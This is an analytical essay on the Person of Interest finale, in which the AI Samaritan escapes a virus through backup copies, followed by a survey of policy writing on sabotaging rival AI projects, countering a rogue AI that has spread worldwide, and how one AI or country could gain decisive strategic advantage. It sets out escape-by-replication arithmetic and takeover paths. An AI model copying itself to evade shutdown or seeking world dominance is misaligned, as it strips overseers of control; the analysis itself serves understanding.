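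The vault server can send copies of Samaritan over a fibre-optic line, so it is not air-gapped, although the characters call it that. Person of Interest Wiki's *return 0* gives a slightly different account, in which the copy gets out through Finch's laptop. In that case, the server may have been properly isolated until Finch plugged in a laptop with an outside connection and so opened the escape route himself.

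A real air gap would have kept out a virus spreading over the internet, but it would also have kept the copy of Samaritan from fleeing when a man walked in with the virus on his laptop. The satellite isn't air-gapped either, although the wiki lists satellites among the places ICE-9 can't reach. A satellite receives radio signals from the ground, and the team uses that link to send the Machine after Samaritan.

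### Reese on the roof

Shaw has already brought Finch a copy of the Machine's core code, and the Machine now asks him to send it to the satellite to fight Samaritan. Finch objects that the Machine never beat Samaritan in simulations. Earlier in the season, he had pitted miniature versions of the two systems against each other on a laptop inside a cage that blocked all signals. The Machine replies that it no longer has the option of losing.

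The satellite will pass overhead in 18 minutes. Samaritan plans to destroy the antenna after using it to upload its own copy, and the Machine warns that whoever makes the upload will not survive. Finch locks Reese in the vault to save him and goes alone, bleeding from a gunshot wound.

But Reese and the Machine had arranged long before to protect Finch. The Machine lets Reese out and sends Finch to the wrong roof with an empty case. Reese appears on the building across the street with the real one. Once the satellite comes into range, he has about three minutes before the missile arrives. When Samaritan's agents reach the roof, the Machine guides his aim, as it once guided Root's. The upload finishes before the agents shoot him, and the missile then destroys the building.

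Samaritan's missile arrived too late to stop Reese from uploading the Machine's copy. Samaritan could hardly have fired much earlier, because it needed the same antenna to send its own copy. Its agents could have destroyed the equipment as soon as that copy was sent, but they seem to have arrived only after Reese had started the upload.

In orbit, the Machine's copy destroys Samaritan's, and the show explains very little about how. One explanation is timing, since according to the wiki, Samaritan's copy was still starting up when the attack began. It was also a compressed version, without the data centres that had given Samaritan its advantage on the ground. The A.V. Club's *The moment that truly matters is Person Of Interest’s last episode* instead traces the victory to the Machine's understanding of people, which Samaritan never had. That fits the episode's theme but is a weaker explanation,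 because it's hard to see how understanding people would help in a fight between two programs on a satellite.

A week later, the Machine's copy returns to the computers in the subway base. It carries little more than its core code, so the old Machine has left it a recorded message about who it was and who its friends were. Nolan, in TV Insider's *The ‘Person of Interest’ Bosses on the Series Finale’s Farewells and* (2016), compared it to "an amnesiac coming to" and finding notes. The Machine has waited in orbit until the virus was gone and then returned, as Samaritan meant to do, so Samaritan's escape plan was evidently sound.

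### What the victory cost

The virus destroys the original Machine, and Reese dies. The episode gives much less detail about the harm to everyone else. News reports describe riots and a collapsing economy, and the virus brings down the global banking system. By the following week, the government has contained it and blamed Chinese hackers. Person of Interest Wiki's list of victims includes each of the main characters' injuries, even a gunshot wound in Shaw's arm, and ends with an "unknown number of others".

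The Collegian's *Person of Interest series finale delivers closure* (2016) was favorable but said the episode could have covered the economic fallout more. The A.V. Club's review described the streets around the team as fairly calm for a world near collapse, and interpreted this as a deliberate choice to make the catastrophe feel small next to the fight. Nolan gave a related reason in TV Insider's *‘Person of Interest’ Bosses Tease the ‘Delicious Fun’ Series Finale* (2016), saying that the show had always worked best in the shadows and that he found it tragic for such a war to end without the world knowing. However, the war would be difficult to keep secret after it had closed the banks.

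The missing victims matter because of what Finch taught the Machine. In a flashback in "If-Then-Else", which PopMatters' *This Is the Next World* quotes at length, he tells it that people are not chess pieces and that it must never value some of them above others. By releasing ICE-9, Finch sacrifices strangers he never sees. A week without banking would leave many people unable to buy food or medicine, and hospitals depend on the networks the virus attacks. Finch seems to know he has no right to do this. When Samaritan asks him in Times Square whether the decision is his to make, he admits that it isn't and says he is making it anyway.

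### Destroying every copy

An attacker who wants to eliminate a program has to destroy all of its copies, while the program needs only one to survive. Suppose an attack destroys each copy with probability p, and that the fate of one copy has no effect on the others. The chance of destroying all n copies is then:

p^n

| Chance of destroying each copy | All of 10 | All of 100 | All of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
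| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A weapon that destroys each copy of a system 99% of the time has at least a 90% chance of destroying all ten copies of a system that has ten. Against a hundred copies, it leaves one survivor on average. To keep a 90% chance of destroying every copy, the attacker has to cut the failure rate tenfold each time the number of copies grows tenfold.

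The vault scene fits this quite well. If Samaritan sent out ten compressed copies and Finch had a 90% chance of catching each, he had only a 35% chance of catching them all, and on average, one would escape.

The same multiplication lowers the odds of Finch's plan, because every stage has to work. He has to steal the virus, add the module, enter Fort Meade, upload the virus, activate it, infect the backup and reach the satellite, and the Machine then has to win there. If each of these eight stages has a 90% chance of success, the whole plan has a 43% chance. At 80% each, it has a 17% chance. The Machine tells Finch early in ".exe" that the plan is a long shot.

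A virus will often violate the assumption that copies survive or die independently. If identical copies share a weakness, whatever kills one will probably kill the rest, so a hundred copies may be hardly safer than one. Keeping copies in different situations protects a program better. If a virus has a 99% chance of killing all 99 online copies together, and one more copy in a vault has an even chance of surviving, the attacker succeeds about half the time. Nearly all of the attacker's risk of failure comes from the vault copy.

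In June 2017, the NotPetya virus reached the network of the shipping company Maersk. Maersk had roughly 150 servers that stored the basic records of who could use its systems, and each was supposed to back up the others. NotPetya wiped them all at once, except for one in Ghana that happened to be offline because of a power cut. Maersk used that server to rebuild its network.

An attacker also has to know how many copies there are. Finch knows about the one in the vault, and everyone in "return 0" treats the copy on the satellite as the last. Samaritan had data centres all over the world and more than a year to prepare, and its code could be compressed enough to run on a satellite. It could easily have put copies in a dozen other vaults. Perhaps it feared that a copy waking up alone would become another rival. But the show doesn't explain why there were so few backups, which makes their small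 number the luckiest part of Finch's victory.

Even much simpler programs have survived attempts by police and security companies to shut them down. Ramnit, a computer worm that criminals used against Windows users, had infected an estimated 3.2 million PCs at its peak in 2015. Europol, the European Union's police agency, and the security company Symantec broke up its network that year. Parts of it survived, and new infections appeared about nine months later. By January 2017, Ramnit was the fifth most active program for stealing from bank accounts.

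### Real viruses

NotPetya is the closest real match for the damage ICE-9 does to bystanders. On 27 June 2017, a year after the finale aired, it hit banks, ministries, newspapers and electricity firms in Ukraine. Companies in France, Germany, the United States, Australia and several other countries also reported infections. The malware looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but paying did not bring the files back. The White House later estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

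The US government blamed the Russian military for the attack, yet Russian companies were among the victims. Whoever releases a virus that spreads by itself has little control over where it goes and may well hurt their own side, though Finch knows in advance that he will.

The damage from ICE-9 would be far greater. The world produced about $75 trillion of goods and services in 2015, or $1.4 trillion a week. If the virus cost a tenth of one week's output, the loss would be about $140 billion, or fourteen times the estimate for NotPetya. A tenth is probably too low, since the banks stop working.

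The quick recovery is harder to believe. Maersk took about ten days to reinstall its computers, with people working around the clock and outside suppliers still able to provide new machines. After a virus on a USB stick got into US military networks in 2008, the Pentagon spent nearly 14 months cleaning it up. ICE-9 affects almost everyone at once, yet within a week Garrison reports that most of the country's networks are back to normal.

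Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in June 2010, is a better comparison for the attack on the vault. Most experts believe that the United States and Israel built it to sabotage Iran's nuclear program. The uranium enrichment plant at Natanz was not connected to the internet, so somebody probably carried the worm in on a USB stick without knowing. It reportedly ruined about a thousand centrifuges. Finch gets past Samaritan's isolation in much the same way, by carrying the virus into the vault.

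Stuxnet also escaped from Natanz and infected computers in many countries, but it did little harm to them because its makers had written it to attack only a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. They could aim it so narrowly because they knew a great deal about their target and had worked on the program since at least 2005. A virus that attacked only Samaritan would have spared the Machine and the banks. It might have been possible, since the two systems had different makers and different code, but Finch had about a week and was using a virus that someone else had written.

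### Whether the ending is too convenient

An all-destroying virus that first appears three episodes before the end can seem too convenient. Uproxx's *Did Person of Interest bring the Samaritan war to a strong close* said that much of the episode ".exe" felt rushed or "simply too easy", given how powerful Samaritan had looked for several seasons. PopMatters called the conclusion "more than a little pat". Its critic, Abigail Nussbaum, thought the finale was trying to return the world to what it was, even though the world had changed too much for that.

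When TVLine asked Nolan whether Finch might have mentioned ICE-9 sooner (*Person Of Interest Bosses Spill Series Finale Secrets, Including Cut 'Reunion' Scene*, 2016), he answered that the idea of a doomsday virus had come up several seasons earlier, when Reese's former CIA partner, Kara Stanton, was trying to get something similar. He called ICE-9 the "nuclear" option. The world could recover from the damage to its economy, but the virus would also kill this version of the Machine, so Finch needed a long time to accept it.

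That is a good explanation of why Finch waited. He spent most of the war trying to save the Machine, and he gave up his rules only after Root's death. It doesn't explain why Samaritan left the virus on a military base or kept so few backups, and those gaps make the victory look easy.

The creators put more weight on sacrifice. Before the finale, Nolan told TV Insider that the way to stop an unstoppable force was "through a great deal of sacrifice". Plageman told TVLine that they had discussed every combination of survivors, and that Reese's death felt the most poetic because of what Finch had hired him to do. Nolan said that Reese had always had "a bullet with his name on it". So they had Reese's death in mind long before they worked out how Samaritan would fall, and his death has much more to do with Reese than with what it takes to defeat a superintelligence. A victory can also involve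 great sacrifice and still depend on the enemy's carelessness.

Critics who admired the finale mostly praised things other than the virus, so a viewer can agree with them and still find the virus convenient. The A.V. Club called the finale perfect for its acting, direction and honesty. In June 2026, The Wertzone, a science fiction blog, called it possibly the show's finest hour and singled out the music and the out-of-order storytelling.

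"return 0" partly answers the complaint Uproxx made a week before the episode aired. If ICE-9 had destroyed Samaritan in ".exe", the ending would have been as easy as the reviewer feared. Because Samaritan has a backup, the virus is not enough, and the last fight depends on a man with a briefcase and three minutes to spare. The writers were right to include the backup, even if they were too generous in letting only one copy escape.

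Nussbaum's objection is partly right as well. Government officials go back to denying that their surveillance program exists, and most people never learn what happened. But the Machine comes back, with only its friends' permission. Greer had warned Finch in ".exe" that another superintelligence would arise sooner or later, and the virus did nothing to prevent that. Plageman told TVLine that a revival of the series could begin from there.

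## Sabotage and shutdown as real answers to a dominant AI

Finch beats a far stronger system by breaking the networks it runs on. Some strategists think governments should prepare to sabotage one another's AI projects in a similar way, in the hope that the threat alone will keep anyone from building a dominant AI.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known plan of this kind comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect great powers to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project before it is finished. A rival that keeps control of the system can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the system may destroy countries that had no part in building it. The threat of sabotage should discourage states from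 starting such a project.

They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither nuclear power could attack without suffering ruin in return. The sabotage would start small and become more severe if the project continued:

| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on a developer's messages, devices and buildings |
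| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, quietly spoiling its training, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to things unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think that strikes will probably be unnecessary, and that a state could not easily protect itself against them. Nothing can currently defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

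In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that nobody will fortify large data centres. They also want states to build data centres far from cities, accept inspections, and explain in advance how they would escalate, so that nobody attacks a site that only runs chatbots.

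Sabotage can work only if a rival can see the project and damage it before the new AI can prevent the attack. The size of today's data centres makes them easier to see and damage, since a site like Huawei's in Inner Mongolia is visible from space.

### Where to draw the line

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, agrees that states will act but doubts that MAIM would restrain them. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis objects first to MAIM's red line, the point at which sabotage would begin. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at an "intelligence recursion", when thousands of AIs do AI research without human help and build their own successors. Abecassis thinks this is far too late, because such a system might soon produce a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal.

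A company can also approach the line gradually, with each model taking over slightly more of the research, so that no single step seems to justify an attack. Epoch AI rates how far AI has automated each research task on a scale of 0 to 5, but nobody has said which score would justify an attack. An earlier line would be hard to limit to dangerous projects, since a model that gets better at ordinary programming also gets better at AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

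Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most forecasts allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, yet no rival has brought down the US power grid. Governments could clarify their limits in talks, and if those failed, the first mild acts of sabotage would show what they would not tolerate.

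This is a good answer to the complaint that the line is vague, but not to the complaint that nobody can see when it is crossed. A national blackout is obvious, whereas a company could automate most of its research without any outward sign. Abecassis would move the line back to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Those are much easier to monitor, but limiting them would also delay many useful kinds of AI.

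### Hidden and scattered projects

Jason Ross Arnold focuses on this difficulty in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Foreign governments can count chips and data centres, but new algorithms may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations by releasing R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its American competitors.

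A government that watches the wrong signs may miss a real breakthrough, or it may attack a rival that is stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service. Arnold also points out that at least a dozen American laboratories develop advanced models, some at several sites, so there is a great deal to watch. Monitoring is also hard for the rival to tell from theft, because information about how far it has got is often useful for catching up.

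Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes war more likely, but they blame the race itself. Countries would spy on one another and panic without MAIM, and inspections would at least give them better information. They add that leading developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings that give off too much heat to go underground easily. That is true of most current projects, though it would not have helped anyone to foresee R1. If governments refuse inspections, a policy of sabotage leaves them as poorly informed as before and more ready to attack. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which published both Arnold's criticism and this reply.)

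### How much sabotage would achieve

Abecassis also doubts that attacks would stop a determined state. Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Developers monitor a model closely during training and can return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. In the war games Abecassis had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both kept going, but more slowly. Espionage, cyberattacks and even strikes had not halted AI development in any of the games.

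A simple calculation shows how large an attack would have to be. Suppose a country's computing capacity doubles every T months and an attack destroys a fraction f of it. If the country keeps building at the same rate, it gets back to where it was after:

delay = T × log₂(1 / (1 − f))

Hendrycks and colleagues note that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade, so 12 months is a reasonable value for the doubling time T. An attack that destroyed 11% of capacity would set the victim back only two months. Destroying half would set it back a year, and destroying 90% about 40 months. Attackers could do better by striking repeatedly or by hitting the chip factories, which would also slow the rebuilding.

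Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, made the related objection that a state loses its AI program whether it gives the program up or a rival destroys it, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even against such a state. Preparing for sabotage would take money and time from its research, and ignoring repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. They also expect few states to be so determined.

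Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimates how likely the whole sequence is:

- There is a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built a superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months.
- If that happened, there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

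Multiplying the three gives 25%, which Delaney presents as the chance that MAIM will slow AI by at least six months. But the second step already includes a delay of that length, so the chance of the delay should be 70% of 60%, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also gives in. These are one person's estimates, but they make MAIM look much less certain than its inventors suggest by calling it the default.

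### Who strikes first

Under MAD, a country that waits is fairly safe, because its enemy knows that it can retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this with a formula for how valuable victory must be before a nuclear first strike is worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the loss from the attempt itself. If D is 1,000 and I is 10, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile if the prize is at least about 122. With a 10% chance, the prize has to be at least 9,100. Hiding missiles in submarines keeps the chance of success low.

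In the paper's model of an AI race, the side that falls behind has no such protection. The winner either dominates completely or loses control of its AI and ruins both sides. Arnold describes how, under MAIM, this could lead each country to expect an attack as soon as it gets close to superintelligence, which gives each a reason to attack sooner.

RAND's Michael Mazarr, who wrote the earlier criticism with Rehman, returns to it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. He thinks a believable threat would be worse, because both sides would be watching each other in a state close to paranoia, which he and his colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

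Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the rules of MAD. They say MAIM does not rely on retaliation, or even on the victim knowing who was responsible. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program before it produces a weapon. But Iran could not respond with nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both could.

Their other defence is that states would begin with milder measures and stop if those worked. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which prefers deterrence to a race, points out that missiles would be the only threat left if developers became very good at keeping out hackers and saboteurs. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes this more likely by urging developers to protect their models from terrorists, since protection good enough for that may also keep out some foreign intelligence services.

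Mazarr would protect data centres against both. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and to hide, disperse and harden their systems so that a first strike would fail. RAND's Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise put resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that the United States should reassure its rivals out of self-interest, because it would probably lose more from a preventive war than it could gain from being able to overwhelm them.

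Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving through many small and uneven advances, so that no single moment seems decisive. The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic makes that assumption harder to rely on. The plan also needs promises that a much stronger country would have little reason to keep. This is the commitment problem Fearon described, and Mazarr admits that promises alone would not be enough. MAIM is meant to solve that problem by keeping each side able to hurt the other. It is a serious answer, but it works only while each side can see what it is threatening and neither becomes too afraid to act.

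### Talks between the United States and China

The US and China had already held talks on AI safety, and in autumn 2026 they agreed to continue them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported a proposal for the countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, despite accusations of AI theft and a general lack of trust.

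Presidents Trump and Xi then held a two-day summit in Washington. It ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of*), but the governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Their statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ in wording: the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". "Super Intelligence" is only Trump's preferred name for AI, so the channel is not limited to systems far beyond human ability. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

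The channel was still a plan when Bessent described it at a gala in New York on 10 November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), he said the dialogue would also cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, though the United States had just tightened its limits on chip exports to China. A day later, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). By 28 November, neither side had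 explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, such as a government mistaking a rival's runaway AI for a deliberate attack. It fits Mazarr's approach at least as well as it fits MAIM. Covert sabotage works best when the saboteur keeps quiet, so a government that had secretly damaged a rival's training run would have good reason to lie if the rival called to ask. A channel for warnings also falls far short of the inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues want.

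### Fighting an AI that has already spread

MAIM is meant to stop an AI project while it is still in known buildings. In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do if that failed. He assumes that an AI outside human control has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. He looks only at measures with global reach that the United States could take quickly and alone.

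| Option | Purpose | Harm to people | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions high above the Earth | Damage the AI's electronics with an electromagnetic pulse | Huge damage to power and communications, and a risk of nuclear war | Buildings and modern equipment may protect the computers |
| Global internet shutdown | Stop copies of the AI from spreading and coordinating | Severe disruption to finance, public safety and infrastructure | The internet has no single off switch, and the AI may find other routes |
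| Specialised AI tools | Use up the computing power the AI needs, or hunt down its copies | Less direct harm, but the tools might escape control | Nobody knows whether they could beat a capable AI |

Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the first option for an attack on them. It would also damage the equipment people would need to keep fighting, which could leave them worse off if the AI survived in protected machines or came back from a backup. An internet shutdown would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to organise.

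Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other options, though they are still speculative. A program built to hunt a rogue AI may need as much independence as its target, and more independence would make it harder to control. However, it could openly use entire data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines.

He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, so governments should plan joint responses in advance and try above all to prevent such a crisis. RAND has rehearsed part of this. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which people playing senior US security officials had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

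Vermeer deliberately left local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, out of the verdict. He expects those to be better when people know where the AI is.

### Finch's attack by these standards

ICE-9 spreads like the AI tools Vermeer describes and has the side effects of the internet shutdown he describes. Vermeer suggests sending in AI tools first and restricting the internet afterwards, but Finch does the reverse. He has little choice, because Samaritan has the data centres that are supposed to be the main advantage of the AI hunting it. The virus has to take them away before the Machine can fight Samaritan's last copy on the satellite. If that copy had won, Finch would have caused the outcome Vermeer warns about, in which a restored AI faces people whose networks no longer work.

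His attack fits MAIM less well:

| What MAIM needs | What happens in the show |
|---|---|
| The attacker can see the project | Partly met. The Machine sees Samaritan coming, but Finch gets only a congressman's number. |
| The attacker can reach it | Met. Root gets altered servers into a data centre, and Finch gets into the NSA and the bank vault. |
| The attack comes in time | Not met. Finch releases the virus nineteen months after Samaritan comes online. |
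| The attacker is a state | Not met. Finch is a private citizen in hiding. |
| The target knows about the threat | Not met until the virus is already on Samaritan's network. |

The time to sabotage Samaritan was early 2014, before it was running, when Root tried and failed to keep its chip from Decima. The seven servers she altered are the series' best example of covertly sabotaging a system before it runs, but she used them to hide people, not to disable Samaritan. The McCourt case also illustrates Arnold's worry about false alarms, since Finch's team could not tell a necessary attack from a murder.

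As a private citizen, Finch is harder to deter than a government. A state has cities and an economy to protect, and it can negotiate on behalf of its people. Samaritan is already trying to kill Finch and has killed Root, so it has little left to threaten him with. Hendrycks and colleagues want only rational actors to have dangerous AI capabilities, by which they mainly mean responsible states. Finch's readiness to harm strangers is a fair argument for that restriction, even though he is on the sympathetic side.

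Announcing the threat would not have solved Finch's secrecy problem, because it would have given Samaritan some reason to leave him alone but a much stronger reason to destroy the virus and kill the only man preparing to use it. A threat deters best when the target cannot remove it by striking first, and Finch had nothing like the hidden submarines that let a nuclear power retaliate after an attack. The threat does seem to have some effect, since Greer offers to share power once the virus is in place, but by then Finch is his prisoner.

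Samaritan's last warning is that the virus will kill the Machine too. This is literal mutual malfunction, but the warning fails because Finch and the Machine have already accepted the loss. MAIM assumes that each side wants to keep its own AI, and a state that was far behind might not care much about losing one. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge a version of this danger, saying that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals.

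The show's government could have stopped Samaritan much more easily if Garrison had refused to restore the government feeds after the New York trial. By the time Control asked him to cut them off a year later, Samaritan had its own companies collecting data, so it might have kept going without him.

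## Whether Samaritan ever held a decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's sense, is a lead big enough to let its holder take over the whole world, whether or not it tries. If Garrison could have ended Samaritan's rise by cutting off its data, Samaritan did not yet have that advantage, even though it could easily kill people in New York.

People who want their own country to win an AI race seldom use Bostrom's term, but some have a similar idea. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* cites Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has written of "robust military superiority".

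### How one project could pull ahead

Bostrom describes an AI's growth with a simple fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the effort doubles while the difficulty halves, the system improves four times as fast. The effort may rise sharply once the system is good enough to work on itself.

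Bostrom gives several reasons why an AI might be easy to improve just when it reaches human level. A single missing insight may have held it back, and once somebody finds that insight, the AI leaps far past people. It may have read very little, and could absorb a great library within weeks. Its owners can also buy more computers, and a program that runs on one PC could run on thousands for about a million dollars. Claypool's Samaritan resembles the first case, except that it lacked a chip rather than an insight.

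Whether one project can then dominate depends on how long the rise takes compared with the gap to the next project. A project with a six-month lead would finish before anyone else began if the rise took a week, but if it took twenty years, a rival would have plenty of time to copy, spy and find allies. Bostrom thought that a rise of months or years could end with or without one project dominating. *The polarity problem* makes the same comparison for AIs that seek power, since the first to gain a lot of it would probably stop the others while they were still too weak to defend themselves.

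The size of the jump in productivity matters too. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars. If the team became a thousand times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. If it became ten thousand times as productive, it would have only a modest fraction of world output. Christiano also thought that a suddenly rich company was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize other people's. He was replying to a participant who had argued that a project wouldn't need half the world economy if it could control the right part, such as the armies. Greer tries this approach when he obtains the US government's surveillance network through one frightened senator.

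### Why a leader might hold back

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not use its monopoly to conquer the world. Bostrom thought human organisations show such restraint because their leaders follow moral rules, tend to be cautious when they have a lot to lose, and can't be certain that their subordinates will go along with a takeover. An AI might have fewer of these reasons for restraint, especially if it could staff the whole operation with copies that shared its goals.

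A member of KatjaGrace's reading group illustrated the point about caution with a gamble that offers a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of destruction. A government would probably refuse it, but an AI that cared only about the average outcome might accept if it valued ruling the world highly enough.

The Machine is the only working superintelligence in the show for nine years, an even longer monopoly than the United States had. It never tries to take over in that time, but this tells us less about its character than it seems to, because Finch's nightly deletions limit both what it can do and what it wants.

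### Can a slower rise be enough?

Many people doubt that any AI will get far ahead of the others in a week. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30% chance that one project would gain the ability to take over the world.

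He borrowed the Elo rating from chess, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time. Germany in 1939, he guessed, would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He thought that several times in the last three centuries, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Nobody did, because no country was ever 30 years ahead of its rivals. But if progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 years or even 0.3 years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was before. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. For example, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb, even with spies inside the Manhattan Project.

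Kokotajlo later corrected a mistake in this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. If a company is 100 ideas ahead and its rival finds 50 a year, the company has a two-year lead. If the rival starts finding 500 a year, the same 100 ideas give the company a lead of only about ten weeks. To stay two years ahead, it would need 1,000 secret ideas. So when most progress comes from public research, a lead in time shrinks by itself as research speeds up.

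He did not give up the conclusion entirely. He thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of such a period would probably get far enough ahead. He also stressed that a small organisation can gain control of a large one. The company he had in mind would take over the US government from inside, through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery", rather than fight it. Decima does much the same, using stock tips, a fake terrorist group and a bomb.

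Alexey Turchin, who works on global catastrophic risks, thinks a decisive strategic advantage might require only narrow AI, which is good at particular tasks but has no general intelligence. He expects the most probable source to be the secret service of a nuclear power, and names the NSA and the Chinese government as the most likely places. An agency could use software to find patterns in mass surveillance data, and so learn where an enemy keeps its weapons or how to blackmail its leaders. Turchin expects the advantage to last no more than about a year. He wants its owner to use that time to set up a global "AI police" that predicts who will commit terrorism or build dangerous AI and stops them. Finch built the Machine to do much the same job, apart from policing AI development.

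Private companies now build the most capable AI, so an agency would probably need to work with one, as the show's government does with Decima. Turchin also points out that an agency might have a decisive advantage without knowing it. In 1947 the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union hinted that the bomb was no longer a secret, which left the size of the American lead in doubt. Anyone who wanted to be sure of such an advantage would first need to see everything their opponents had.

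### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also come to dominate by growing faster than the rest of the world, without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) takes up this possibility. Two economies that grow at the same steady percentage stay in the same ratio, just as two AIs with the same doubling time do. But AI that can do all human work would let a country turn its output into more workers, which would produce more output. Growth itself would then speed up, and a larger economy would speed up sooner. Forethought uses this formula for an economy that starts at Y₀, where k is a constant:

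Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Under this formula, output becomes infinite after a time of 1/(kY₀), so it can't describe the real world all the way. It does show how a moderate lead could grow. If one bloc starts with 60% of the world economy and the other with 40%, and they neither trade nor copy each other, the gap widens like this:

| Share of the leader's time to infinity that has passed | Leader's output relative to the rest | Leader's share of the world economy |
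|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 50% | 2 | 67% |
| 90% | 6 | 86% |
| 99% | 51 | 98% |

A country with less than half the world economy can't outgrow the rest if the other countries trade with one another, because they would then be the larger bloc. Copying is the more serious obstacle. A follower can take apart a leader's robot or train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, and the leader's companies would want to sell both robots and access to their models. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* concludes that the leading country could probably do it, but only with a large, well-organised effort to keep its technology at home. One reader replied in the comments that secrets would become much easier to keep once AIs did all the sensitive work, because no human spy could join a company staffed by AIs.

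Forethought also asks whether a single company could do it. If the company somehow obtained $1 trillion worth of machines and factories, and these doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion worth after nine months, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Forethought considers this possible but unlikely. Samaritan owns technology companies all over the world, but the show gives no sign of factories that multiply like this, so its power has to come from controlling what other people own.

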